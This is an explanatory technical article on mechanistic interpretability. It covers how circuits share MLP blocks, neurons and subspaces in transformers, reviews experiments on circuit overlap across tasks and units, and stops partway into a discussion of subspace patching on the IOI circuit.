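# Superposition and shared subspaces in MLP layers: choosing the units of a mechanistic decomposition

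## What it means for circuits to share an MLP

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers usually divide the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test the explanation by experiment. The later steps depend on how the network is divided. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, the obvious parts are the ones engineers built in: layers, and within them attention heads, MLP blocks and single neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide this way. Single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and experiments that edit whole layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a part.

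Much of the difficulty in choosing units comes from circuits sharing an MLP. Two behaviours that have little to do with each other, such as adding numbers and answering a school science question, can run through the same MLP block. The significance of this overlap depends on what happens inside the block.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for that token. Every layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Because the stream's content is a sum, a late layer can directly read what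 a much earlier layer wrote. A final matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, linearly transforms the vectors there, and adds their weighted average to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel. Each works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write in separate directions and never interact.

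An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x+b)$ is the activation of one neuron. Neuron $i$ has a row of input weights $r_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a column of output weights $c_i$, and the output of the block is a sum over neurons:

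$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(r_i\cdot x + b_i)\,c_i$$

A neuron's row of input weights determines which inputs activate it, and its column of output weights determines what it adds to the residual stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again, so some crowding in the stream looks unavoidable.

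The word "component" will always mean a whole MLP block or a whole attention head.

### Circuits, features and the tools for finding them

A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with their connections, that accounts for a given behaviour. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

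Researchers find circuits mainly by intervening on the network. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures how much worse the network does. Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value from a run on another input, say the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. If the answer shifts towards "John", the unit carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The two tests can disagree, because a unit with the same activation on both prompts scores zero under patching even if ablating it would badly hurt performance. Neither test shows that a unit is specific to one task. A unit may be necessary for one task only because it is necessary for every task, a point that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) makes about circuits in general.

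A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. The distance along that direction gives the strength of the property. Researchers don't have a list of a language model's features, so they estimate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. Both methods give approximations, which are sometimes poor. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE with a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4 raised its prediction error to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also object that an SAE describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but leaves the mechanism itself, which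 is in the weights, for later analysis.

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead and writes them as a sum of parts. The network needs only a few of these parts on any one input. Subcomponents, the parts that matter most here, are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix, each the outer product of two vectors.

### Superposition and polysemanticity

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and superposition is one possible cause. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data can represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features directions that are not quite perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the others appear slightly active too. If features are sparse, so that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom active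 together, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the remaining interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through nearly the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, are independently present with probability $p$, and the network stores both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading them back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ gives the right answer unless both are present, in which case $h=0$ and both look absent. This recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers one half, however rare the features are. So whether two features fit into one dimension depends on the readout, and an MLP block, having a nonlinearity, can recover information that a linear probe would miss.

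Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and reversing the rotation recovers both features exactly. Shi and colleagues also review models that have enough neurons for every feature but still represent several features on one neuron because of random initialisation. They therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Listing what activates a neuron is not enough to establish either condition.

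The discussion so far concerns storage, but an MLP block also computes new functions of its input. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can do this in superposition too, by training a ReLU network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the solution without superposition uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. When trained on 100 sufficiently sparse features, the 40-neuron network used the same neuron for several features and represented more features than it had neurons.

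In a smaller network they traced one of the tricks involved. A neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −½ and writes to their respective outputs with weights ½ and 2. When the first feature equals 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so the first output correctly receives 1 but the second receives a spurious 4. When the second feature equals −1, the activation is ½, so the second output correctly receives 1 and the first receives only a spurious ¼. The interference therefore falls almost entirely on the second output. Another neuron pushes that output below zero and a final ReLU sets it to zero, so anyone who examined the first neuron alone would misjudge what the pair computes.

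According to bounds collected by Shi and colleagues, the number of sparse features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, but the number of outputs it can compute for certain families of logical tasks grows at most roughly with the square of the width.

### Four degrees of sharing

Two circuits share a block when both depend on something the block writes. They share a neuron when it is active in both and contributes to both. They share weights when both use the same entries of $W_{\text{in}}$ or $W_{\text{out}}$, or the same subcomponents.

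An activation subspace is a set of directions within a layer's activations that is closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or a plane. Two circuits at least partly share a subspace when the activations that carry their information vary along overlapping directions. For single directions, the cosine of the angle between them measures the overlap, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical.

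Circuits that share a neuron also share its block, but they can share neurons without sharing a subspace, or share a subspace without sharing neurons. For the first case, suppose two neurons have activations near 2. One circuit signals by moving both up or down together, and the other by raising one and lowering the other. Both circuits use both neurons, but their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so a later layer can read either signal without interference from the other. For the second case, suppose one circuit supplies a positive number along some input direction and the other supplies a negative number along the same direction. A ReLU neuron with a positive weight on that direction responds only to the first circuit, and one with a negative weight responds only to the second, so the circuits share the input subspace but no neurons.

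### Two circuits and three neurons

Suppose a ReLU block has a two-dimensional input, zero biases, and three neurons with input rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and output columns $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, respectively. Circuit A supplies the input (1, 0), which gives activations (1, 0, 1) and the output $c_1 + c_3$. Circuit B supplies (0, 1), which gives (0, 1, 1) and the output $c_2 + c_3$.

Circuits A and B share the block and neuron 3. The neuron's activation is $1\cdot x_1 + 1\cdot x_2$, where A uses only the first input weight and B only the second, so the only weights of neuron 3 they share are in its output column. The two inputs are perpendicular, but the two activation vectors have a cosine of 0.5, so the overlap arises inside the block.

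Sharing neuron 3 does no harm in this case. If both circuits run at once, the input is (1, 1), the activations are (1, 1, 2), and the output is exactly the sum of the two separate outputs. But this depends on the signs of the inputs. If B sometimes supplied (0, −1) while A was running, neuron 3 would receive 1 − 1 = 0, and A's output would lose its $c_3$ term.

If B's input changes to (0.6, 0.8), its length is still 1, but its cosine with A's input is 0.6, and the activations become (0.6, 0.8, 1.4).

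| | A: (1, 0) | B: (0, 1) | B changed: (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, row (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 2, row (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Neuron 3, row (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Cosine with A at the input | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cosine with A across the neurons | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The rows for the neurons form a small sharing pattern, which is a table of which circuits use which units of a stated kind. After the change, B drives A's neuron as well as its own, so any later layer that uses $c_1$ to detect circuit A will receive $0.6\,c_1$ when only B is running. Ablation also affects the two circuits unequally, since removing the neurons that A uses still leaves B with $0.8\,c_2$, but removing the neurons that B uses leaves A with nothing.

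This is arguably not superposition, because the two directions overlap but lie in a two-dimensional space, where different weights could have kept them apart. For example, a neuron with input row (1, −0.75) gives 1 on A's input and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on B's. This no longer works if a third circuit has its own direction in the same plane, since only a zero row can ignore two different directions in a plane. The nonlinearity then has to filter out the other circuits' inputs. A neuron with row (1, 0) and bias −0.6 gives 0 on B's input and 0.4 on A's, which a longer output column could scale back up. But if A and B run together, it gives 1.0 where it should give 0.4, so the filter is reliable only to the extent that the circuits are sparse and rarely run together.

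Cutting up the weights gives a different answer again. The input matrix of the changed example is a sum of two rank-one pieces:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\\1.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

On A's input, only the first piece contributes to the activations, and on B's input, only the second does. So with this split, the two circuits share no subcomponent of the input matrix, even though they share every neuron A uses. But the result depends on how the matrix is split. Infinitely many other splits add up to the same matrix, and this one was chosen with the two inputs already known.

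### Why two circuits might share a unit

A unit may matter for two tasks because both tasks run the same algorithm. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task in which the model reads about objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and must name the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important attention heads (78%). In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word, and their signal guides other heads that copy a word from the context into the prediction.

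An overlap count alone could not have established that, but an intervention gives better evidence. In IOI, certain heads steer the copying away from the repeated name. In the colour task, these heads were active but gave a noisy signal. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in IOI, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as the IOI account predicts. The study does not settle the question for MLP blocks, because the researchers patched only the paths between attention heads and let the blocks recompute.

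Circuits may also share a unit because every task needs it. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks plausibly do general work, such as storing knowledge, mapping tokens into a usable space and adjusting positional information, in which case they would appear in any circuit. They find heavy overlap between whole-component circuits even for unrelated tasks, and they criticize earlier studies of reuse, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, for not distinguishing a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. A shared answer format can also make this distinction harder to draw. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that attention heads selected on symbolic prompts also had an effect on natural-language prompts. However, both tasks had yes-or-no answers, so the paper leaves open whether the shared heads gather evidence or only handle the answer.

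The last possibility is packing, in which unrelated computations occupy one unit, either because space is short or by an accident of training. Li and Subramani note that two tasks automatically share a block if they use different features of it. They offer this as an explanation for the overlap in language models but do not measure how much of the overlap it accounts for. The absolute-value networks are a demonstrated case of packing, but they are toy models.

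A good decomposition should keep a unit whole if two tasks use it to run the same algorithm, because splitting it would hide a real generalisation, but it should split a unit that holds two computations packed together.

It can be hard to tell which case applies, as neuron 3 shows in the first version of the example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its output $c_3$ might mean "a word was repeated", which later layers use in the same way for both tasks. It might be a constant that later layers need on every input. Or it could be a sum of two unrelated messages, $c_3 = u_A + u_B$, with the other neurons cancelling the message that the active circuit doesn't need. If $c_1 = v_A - u_B$ and $c_2 = v_B - u_A$, then circuit A writes $v_A + u_A$ and circuit B writes $v_B + u_B$, with no interference in either output.

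The neuron activations are identical in all of these cases. Ablating neuron 3 always removes $c_3$ from both circuits, and patching its activation from a run of B into a run of A changes nothing, since the value is 1 in both. Testing a third, unrelated task would help expose a constant that every input needs. Telling a common algorithm from packing requires looking at what later layers read from $c_3$, and whether it is one direction or two. Blocks and neurons are both too coarse to capture that difference. The remaining questions are which kind of unit distinguishes these cases, and whether a method can find such units in a network whose circuits nobody knows beforehand.

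## Six tasks in five language models: overlap among layers, heads, neurons and features

Extracting circuits for the same tasks from both whole components and neurons can show how much the choice of unit matters. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks in five language models. The component circuits were nearly the same for every task. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but most of their neurons also changed from one example of a task to the next.

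The six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage (CopyColors), and two sets of multiple-choice school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The five models are Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. They have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

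### From attribution scores to a task circuit

Li and Subramani pair each prompt $x$ with a corrupted prompt $x'$ that has a different right answer. For addition this is another sum, for IOI the same sentence with the two names exchanged, and for the multiple-choice tasks the same question with the options in a different order. Patching every unit in turn would take one run of the model per unit, so they estimate the effect from a gradient. If $a_c$ is the activation of unit $c$ and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer, the score is

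$$\left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

This is how far patching would move the activation, times how sensitive the answer is to that movement. A gradient at a single point can mislead because it may be close to zero even if the activation matters. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over five points on the line between the token embeddings of the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) takes one gradient but freezes parts of the network. For example, it treats attention weights as constants and replaces each activation function with multiplication by the factor it applied on that run. Both methods only select units, and the ablations afterwards run on the unmodified model.

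The choice of corrupted prompt limits what a circuit can contain. When a multiple-choice question comes before its options and the corrupted prompt only reorders those options, the two prompts are identical until the options begin, so every unit scores zero on the question's tokens. A circuit for science questions found this way leaves out whatever the model computes over the question and is largely a circuit for finding the letter next to the right answer.

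The circuit $C_i$ for example $i$ consists of the top K% of units by absolute score. The task's circuit $S_P$ consists of the units that appear in at least P% of the circuits for its 1,000 examples. The main results use K = 10 and P = 50.

Researchers usually ask whether a circuit is necessary and whether it is sufficient to do the task alone. Li and Subramani add two criteria, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples, which they measure as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

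$$\text{reuse} = \text{average over examples } i \text{ of } |C_i \cap S_P| \,/\, |C_i|$$

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) had already proposed a similar criterion, the consistency of a model's circuit across subtasks. To measure necessity, Li and Subramani set the circuit's activations to zero, do the same to a random set with the same number of units of each type, and divide the difference between the two accuracies by the intact model's accuracy.

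Specificity concerns other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of accuracy points that task A loses when they zero the circuit of task B. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means the other tasks' circuits do as much damage to task A, on average, as A's own circuit does. Both terms measure damage to A, so a fragile task doesn't get a large gap just because it is fragile. Li and Subramani compare the circuits themselves using Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

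### Nearly the same components for every task

| K = 10%, P = 50% | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent, and under EAP-IG they are necessary, but they are hardly specific. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points each; in the other three models it is roughly zero. Ablating RelP's component circuits also does barely more damage than ablating random ones.

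Under EAP-IG, component circuits for two different tasks have a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of 10% of the components. In the Gemma models, the overlap between tasks ranges from 0.62 to 1. The two tasks with identical circuits are evaluating Boolean expressions and completing IOI sentences.

This overlap is less surprising than the random figure of 0.05 suggests, because MLP blocks dominate the top of the ranking and a model has few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Its addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads. The other tasks' circuits contain about 21 MLP blocks on average, so they would share 19 or 20 with addition even if the blocks were picked at random, and they actually share 20. In this model, we can learn little about the tasks from the overlap except that MLP blocks score highly.

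Llama 3.2 3B provides better evidence of overlap. Its six circuits each contain between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. If circuits of the same sizes were chosen at random, about three blocks would be common to all six tasks, but Li and Subramani find 14, along with three attention heads. So the tasks do depend on many of the same blocks.

These counts also show how coarse the ablation is. Addition's circuit in Llama 3.2 3B includes every MLP block, so zeroing it removes all MLP computation, and it would be surprising if the model could still do the other tasks. The random control has a related problem in Gemma 2 2B. If a circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks, any other set of 24 would share at least 22 blocks with it.

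Li and Subramani also zeroed only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. Zeroing these exclusive components generally hurt other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. Addition was the exception. Zeroing its exclusive components cut accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25%. This comparison is harder to interpret than the specificity gap because it compares different tasks, and a model that still answers multiple-choice questions with some letter still scores at chance.

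Of the three heads common to all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B, one puts 76% of its attention from the last token on the beginning-of-text token, which is called an attention sink. Another puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI, so it seems to attend to whichever tokens are relevant in the prompt. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 shared blocks do.

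Changing the scoring method alters a component circuit more than changing the task does under EAP-IG. For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits have a mean overlap of 0.23. One could prefer EAP-IG for components because its circuits are more necessary. For neurons, the two methods tie on necessity (0.49 and 0.50), although their circuits overlap by less than 0.3 on every task except addition. Two largely different sets of neurons can apparently be equally necessary for a task, so a successful ablation does not show that a circuit is the only candidate.

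Reuse can also be high before a model has learned the task. Li and Subramani tracked component circuits across the published training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. With the stricter threshold P = 95%, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, when the model was still near chance on addition, CopyColors and ARC. Something other than a working algorithm must have produced that consistency, perhaps the fixed prompt format.

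### Different neurons for each task, and for each example

With neurons as units, the circuits become specific to a task but are no longer consistent across its examples. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own neuron circuit lowers performance on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit does. But the median reuse is 3.9%, and no neuron recurs in every example of a task. The gap depends on circuit size, and falls to 18.1 points at K = 30%.

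A reuse of 3.9% is low but far above chance. If each example picked a tenth of the neurons at random, essentially none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. The few neurons that recur can also matter a lot. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has 173 of the 239,616 neurons, and removing them cuts accuracy on the task by more than half, to roughly the level of guessing among four options.

Li and Subramani report that neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, with a Jaccard score of at most 0.19 for every pair except the two ARC tasks, which reach 0.35 to 0.56. The scores are low partly because a Jaccard score must be low when one circuit is much larger than the other. The CopyColors circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 6,874 neurons, so even if it contained all 173 ARC Challenge neurons, the score would be only 0.025. The reported counts imply that ARC Challenge shares at least a fifth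 of its neurons, on average, with each of the four tasks other than ARC Easy. Most of its neurons are still not shared, but calling the overlap "near zero" overstates the separation for the small circuits.

In other models, some neurons do seem to matter for many different tasks. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many small MLPs, and a router selects a few of them for each token. They ranked the model's neurons by the squared gradients of their weights on each of eight benchmarks and took the top half each time. About 4.9% of the neurons were in the top half on all eight, compared with the 0.4% expected if the eight selections were independent. Removing these neurons reduced the scores on every benchmark to nearly zero.

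The same study suggests that neurons with a general function can look like a circuit for one task. Zeroing the 12 neurons that scored highest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, cut accuracy there from 35.9% to 0.8%, but scores on knowledge benchmarks only fell from 59.8% to 56.7%. Removing the neurons also cut attention to the beginning-of-text token by about 70% in the middle layers, and He and colleagues think that long generated answers depend on this attention sink in a way that one-token answers do not. If so, the neurons are not specific to maths, and removing them hurts GSM8K because it requires long answers. The specificity gap is less exposed to this mistake because it compares different circuits on the same task.

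### Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, for which Google has released SAEs. They used one SAE per layer, each with about 16,000 features, on the residual stream after that layer. The residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier components, so its features are not a finer division of the MLP blocks. The SAEs also leave between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and Li and Subramani held this error fixed while ablating features.

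Features were close to neurons in both consistency and specificity. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. As a share of baseline accuracy, the specificity gap was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not help on the three tasks with the highest reuse.

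Feature circuits were about as necessary as neuron circuits despite being about ten times smaller, averaging 226 units against 2,242. Some of the size difference comes from how the circuits were selected. The top 10% means 10% of all neurons, but only 10% of the features that receive a non-zero score on the example, so an example's feature circuit starts out roughly 8 to 22 times smaller.

IOI differed from the other tasks at both the neuron and feature levels. Removing its neuron circuit left its accuracy unchanged, and so did removing the 256 features that recur across its examples. But removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that select the name vary by example.

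That conclusion raises a doubt about the other tasks, whose prompts also follow fixed formats. Addition has its own format, and CopyColors and the two ARC tasks share a multiple-choice format. The units that recur across a task's examples might process the format rather than perform the task. Removing the recurring neurons destroys performance on these four tasks, but removing neurons that only process the format would also make the model fail. The experiments don't separate these explanations, because no task appears in two formats.

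### What removing a whole block can show

Suppose a block adds a vector $u$ to the residual stream when the model does addition and a perpendicular vector $v$ when it answers a science question, and that separate neurons compute the two. Zeroing the block removes both vectors, so performance drops on both tasks and both circuits include the block. The same would happen if the block did the same computation for both tasks. Overlap between component circuits is therefore evidence that two tasks depend on the same block, but not that they share weights, neurons or directions inside it.

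Zeroing a block can harm a task that gets no useful information from it. The block may have a large average output that later layers have adapted to, and removing it could disrupt them whatever the prompt. Li and Subramani checked for this by replacing activations with their average over the task's corrupted prompts instead of with zero. The accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for components, and the EAP-IG circuits stayed necessary (0.59), so the loss of a constant doesn't explain most of the damage. The shared components carry information that differs between prompts of the same task, but the test doesn't show whether another task's information passes through the same parts of them.

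In the neuron circuits, tasks that need the same blocks depend largely on different neurons, which looks more like several computations in one block than a common algorithm. This need not involve superposition, since a block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, enough for many tasks to use separate ones. Tasks that use separate neurons may still share directions, and testing for this requires intervening on the directions themselves, for example with subspace patching.

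### Overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm

Earlier researchers mostly interpreted overlap as a sign of reuse. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of attention heads were common to IOI and their colour task, and took this as support for general-purpose components. According to Li and Subramani's summary, Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar string-editing operations, and combined these circuits to represent more complex operations.

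Li and Subramani's objection that the shared components may simply be ones every task needs is strong against an overlap count. If addition and science questions already overlap heavily, a high overlap between two similar tasks can't establish much by itself. The objection is weaker against the interventions. Merullo and colleagues repaired the colour task by making four heads behave as they do in IOI, which would not be expected if the heads were just general infrastructure. Combining circuits for simple operations into a more complex one also provides evidence beyond an overlap count. The units also differ, since Merullo and colleagues counted only heads, while most of the components shared by all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B are MLP blocks.

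*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cautions against presuming either reuse or its failure in a new setting. It cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who tested variants of the IOI prompt and found the same circuit with additional input edges. In at least one case, then, a circuit's components stayed the same when the wording changed.

Low overlap is also an unreliable guide to function. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models the same tasks in text and image form, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP neurons at particular token positions. After correction for chance, the text and image circuits shared on average only 18% of these units. They shared 12% at the positions of the question, which was worded identically in both formats.

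Yet performance held up when Nikankin and colleagues replaced the part of the text circuit that handles the question with the corresponding part of the image circuit, or the reverse. The parts that generate the answer were also interchangeable, but the parts that read the list or the picture were not. By this test, circuits with few units in common did equivalent work for much of the task. This could also explain part of the separation between neuron circuits in Li and Subramani's experiments, though most of their tasks are too different for it to explain all of it.

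### Small circuits made of neurons

Low reuse across examples seems to count against neurons as units. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend them in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, arguing that neurons describe circuits about as compactly as SAE features do.

Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". For each of four sentence templates, they score every neuron on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, average the scores, take the $k$ highest as the circuit, and test it on 40 new pairs. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

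To evaluate a circuit $C$, they replace the activation of every unit outside it with its average and measure $m$, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units ablated. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and the other units left intact, so an ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. When the units are MLP neurons, the attention heads are never ablated.

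Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this difference to those comparisons counting each coordinate of the MLP block's output as a neuron. These coordinates are the axes of the residual stream, and nothing in the block's computation singles them out. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with hidden units. Switching from output coordinates to hidden units made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Neurons still did somewhat worse than features under integrated gradients, but switching to RelP closed the gap. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

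The comparison let the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct join the circuit as its own unit, which made it fair to the SAEs in one respect. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons again came close to features. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* shows on three published circuits, including the one for IOI, that faithfulness scores can shift considerably with the details of an ablation. In the experiments without paired sentences, Arora and colleagues therefore also tried setting activations to zero, and neurons remained the most compact choice. The main weakness is that the benchmark is narrow, since every prompt depends on whether one noun is singular or plural.

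A second experiment used questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question had 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them by hand because their automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. For five of the groups, multiplying the activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit were not tested in this way.

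A reuse of 4% is compatible with a stable circuit of 200 neurons. Li and Subramani's circuits at K = 10% contain about 24,000 neurons per example in Gemma 2 2B, so a few hundred neurons could recur every time and still make up only a percent or two. If the recurring neurons rank near the top, reuse should rise as K shrinks. It does for addition in Gemma 2 2B, where 348 neurons recur within the top 1%, so between 7% and 15% of an example's circuit is shared, compared with at most 4% at K = 10%. For IOI and CopyColors, reuse rises only slightly, so a long tail of unimportant neurons explains only part of the low reuse.

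The capitals experiment suggests another part of the explanation for low reuse. Answering a question about a city in Ohio would presumably require Ohio neurons instead of the Texas neurons used for the Dallas question, while the "say a capital" neuron serves both. A circuit extracted from a single example includes parts for the example's content as well as for the procedure, and the content parts should change between examples. Subject-verb agreement involves almost no such content, which may be why its circuit looks so stable. If so, low reuse is not always a fault in the unit. Li and Subramani's measure pools examples that share content with examples that share only a procedure, and a fairer test of consistency would compare the two groups.

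## Finding the subspace a circuit uses inside an MLP

Subspace patching can help test whether two circuits use the same directions inside a block. It replaces only the part of the block's activations that lies in a chosen subspace. To detect sharing, one could find, for each circuit, the subspace whose replacement changes its answer, then compare the two subspaces. But a patch inside a block can change a circuit's answer even if the circuit doesn't use that block, so the first step can find a subspace that the circuit doesn't use.

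### Patching along a direction

Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the neuron activations of a block on prompts A and B, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v$$

The component along $v$ now comes from A, and everything perpendicular to $v$ still comes from B. For a subspace with more dimensions, let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The patched activation is then $a_B + VV^\top(a_A - a_B)$. If the subspace is the whole space, this is ordinary activation patching.

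Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses $v$ by gradient descent. It adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the model's answers the way a hypothesis predicts.

### The IOI circuit

Researchers often test such methods on the circuit that Wang and colleagues (2022) found for IOI in GPT-2 Small. The model has 12 layers, numbered from 0. On "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the circuit works roughly as follows:

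1. By layer 4, attention heads have recorded at "went" that the previous word was "John".
2. By layer 6, heads at the second "John" have found the first one and recorded the name and whether it was the first or second of the two names.
3. In layers 7 and 8, four "S-inhibition" heads copy this information to the last word of the prompt.
4. In layers 9 to 11, "name mover" heads use it to avoid "John", attend to "Mary" instead, and copy that name into the prediction.

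Most of the signal in step 3 concerns position. It steers the name movers away from either the first name or the second, and a single direction could represent this binary variable. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8.

### A patch that works in a block the circuit doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for the position signal in that block anyway. They paired prompts that swap the two names in the first clause but repeat the same name later, so "Mary" is the right answer to both. Patching in the other prompt's position signal should make the name movers avoid "Mary" instead of "John", so the model should answer "John".

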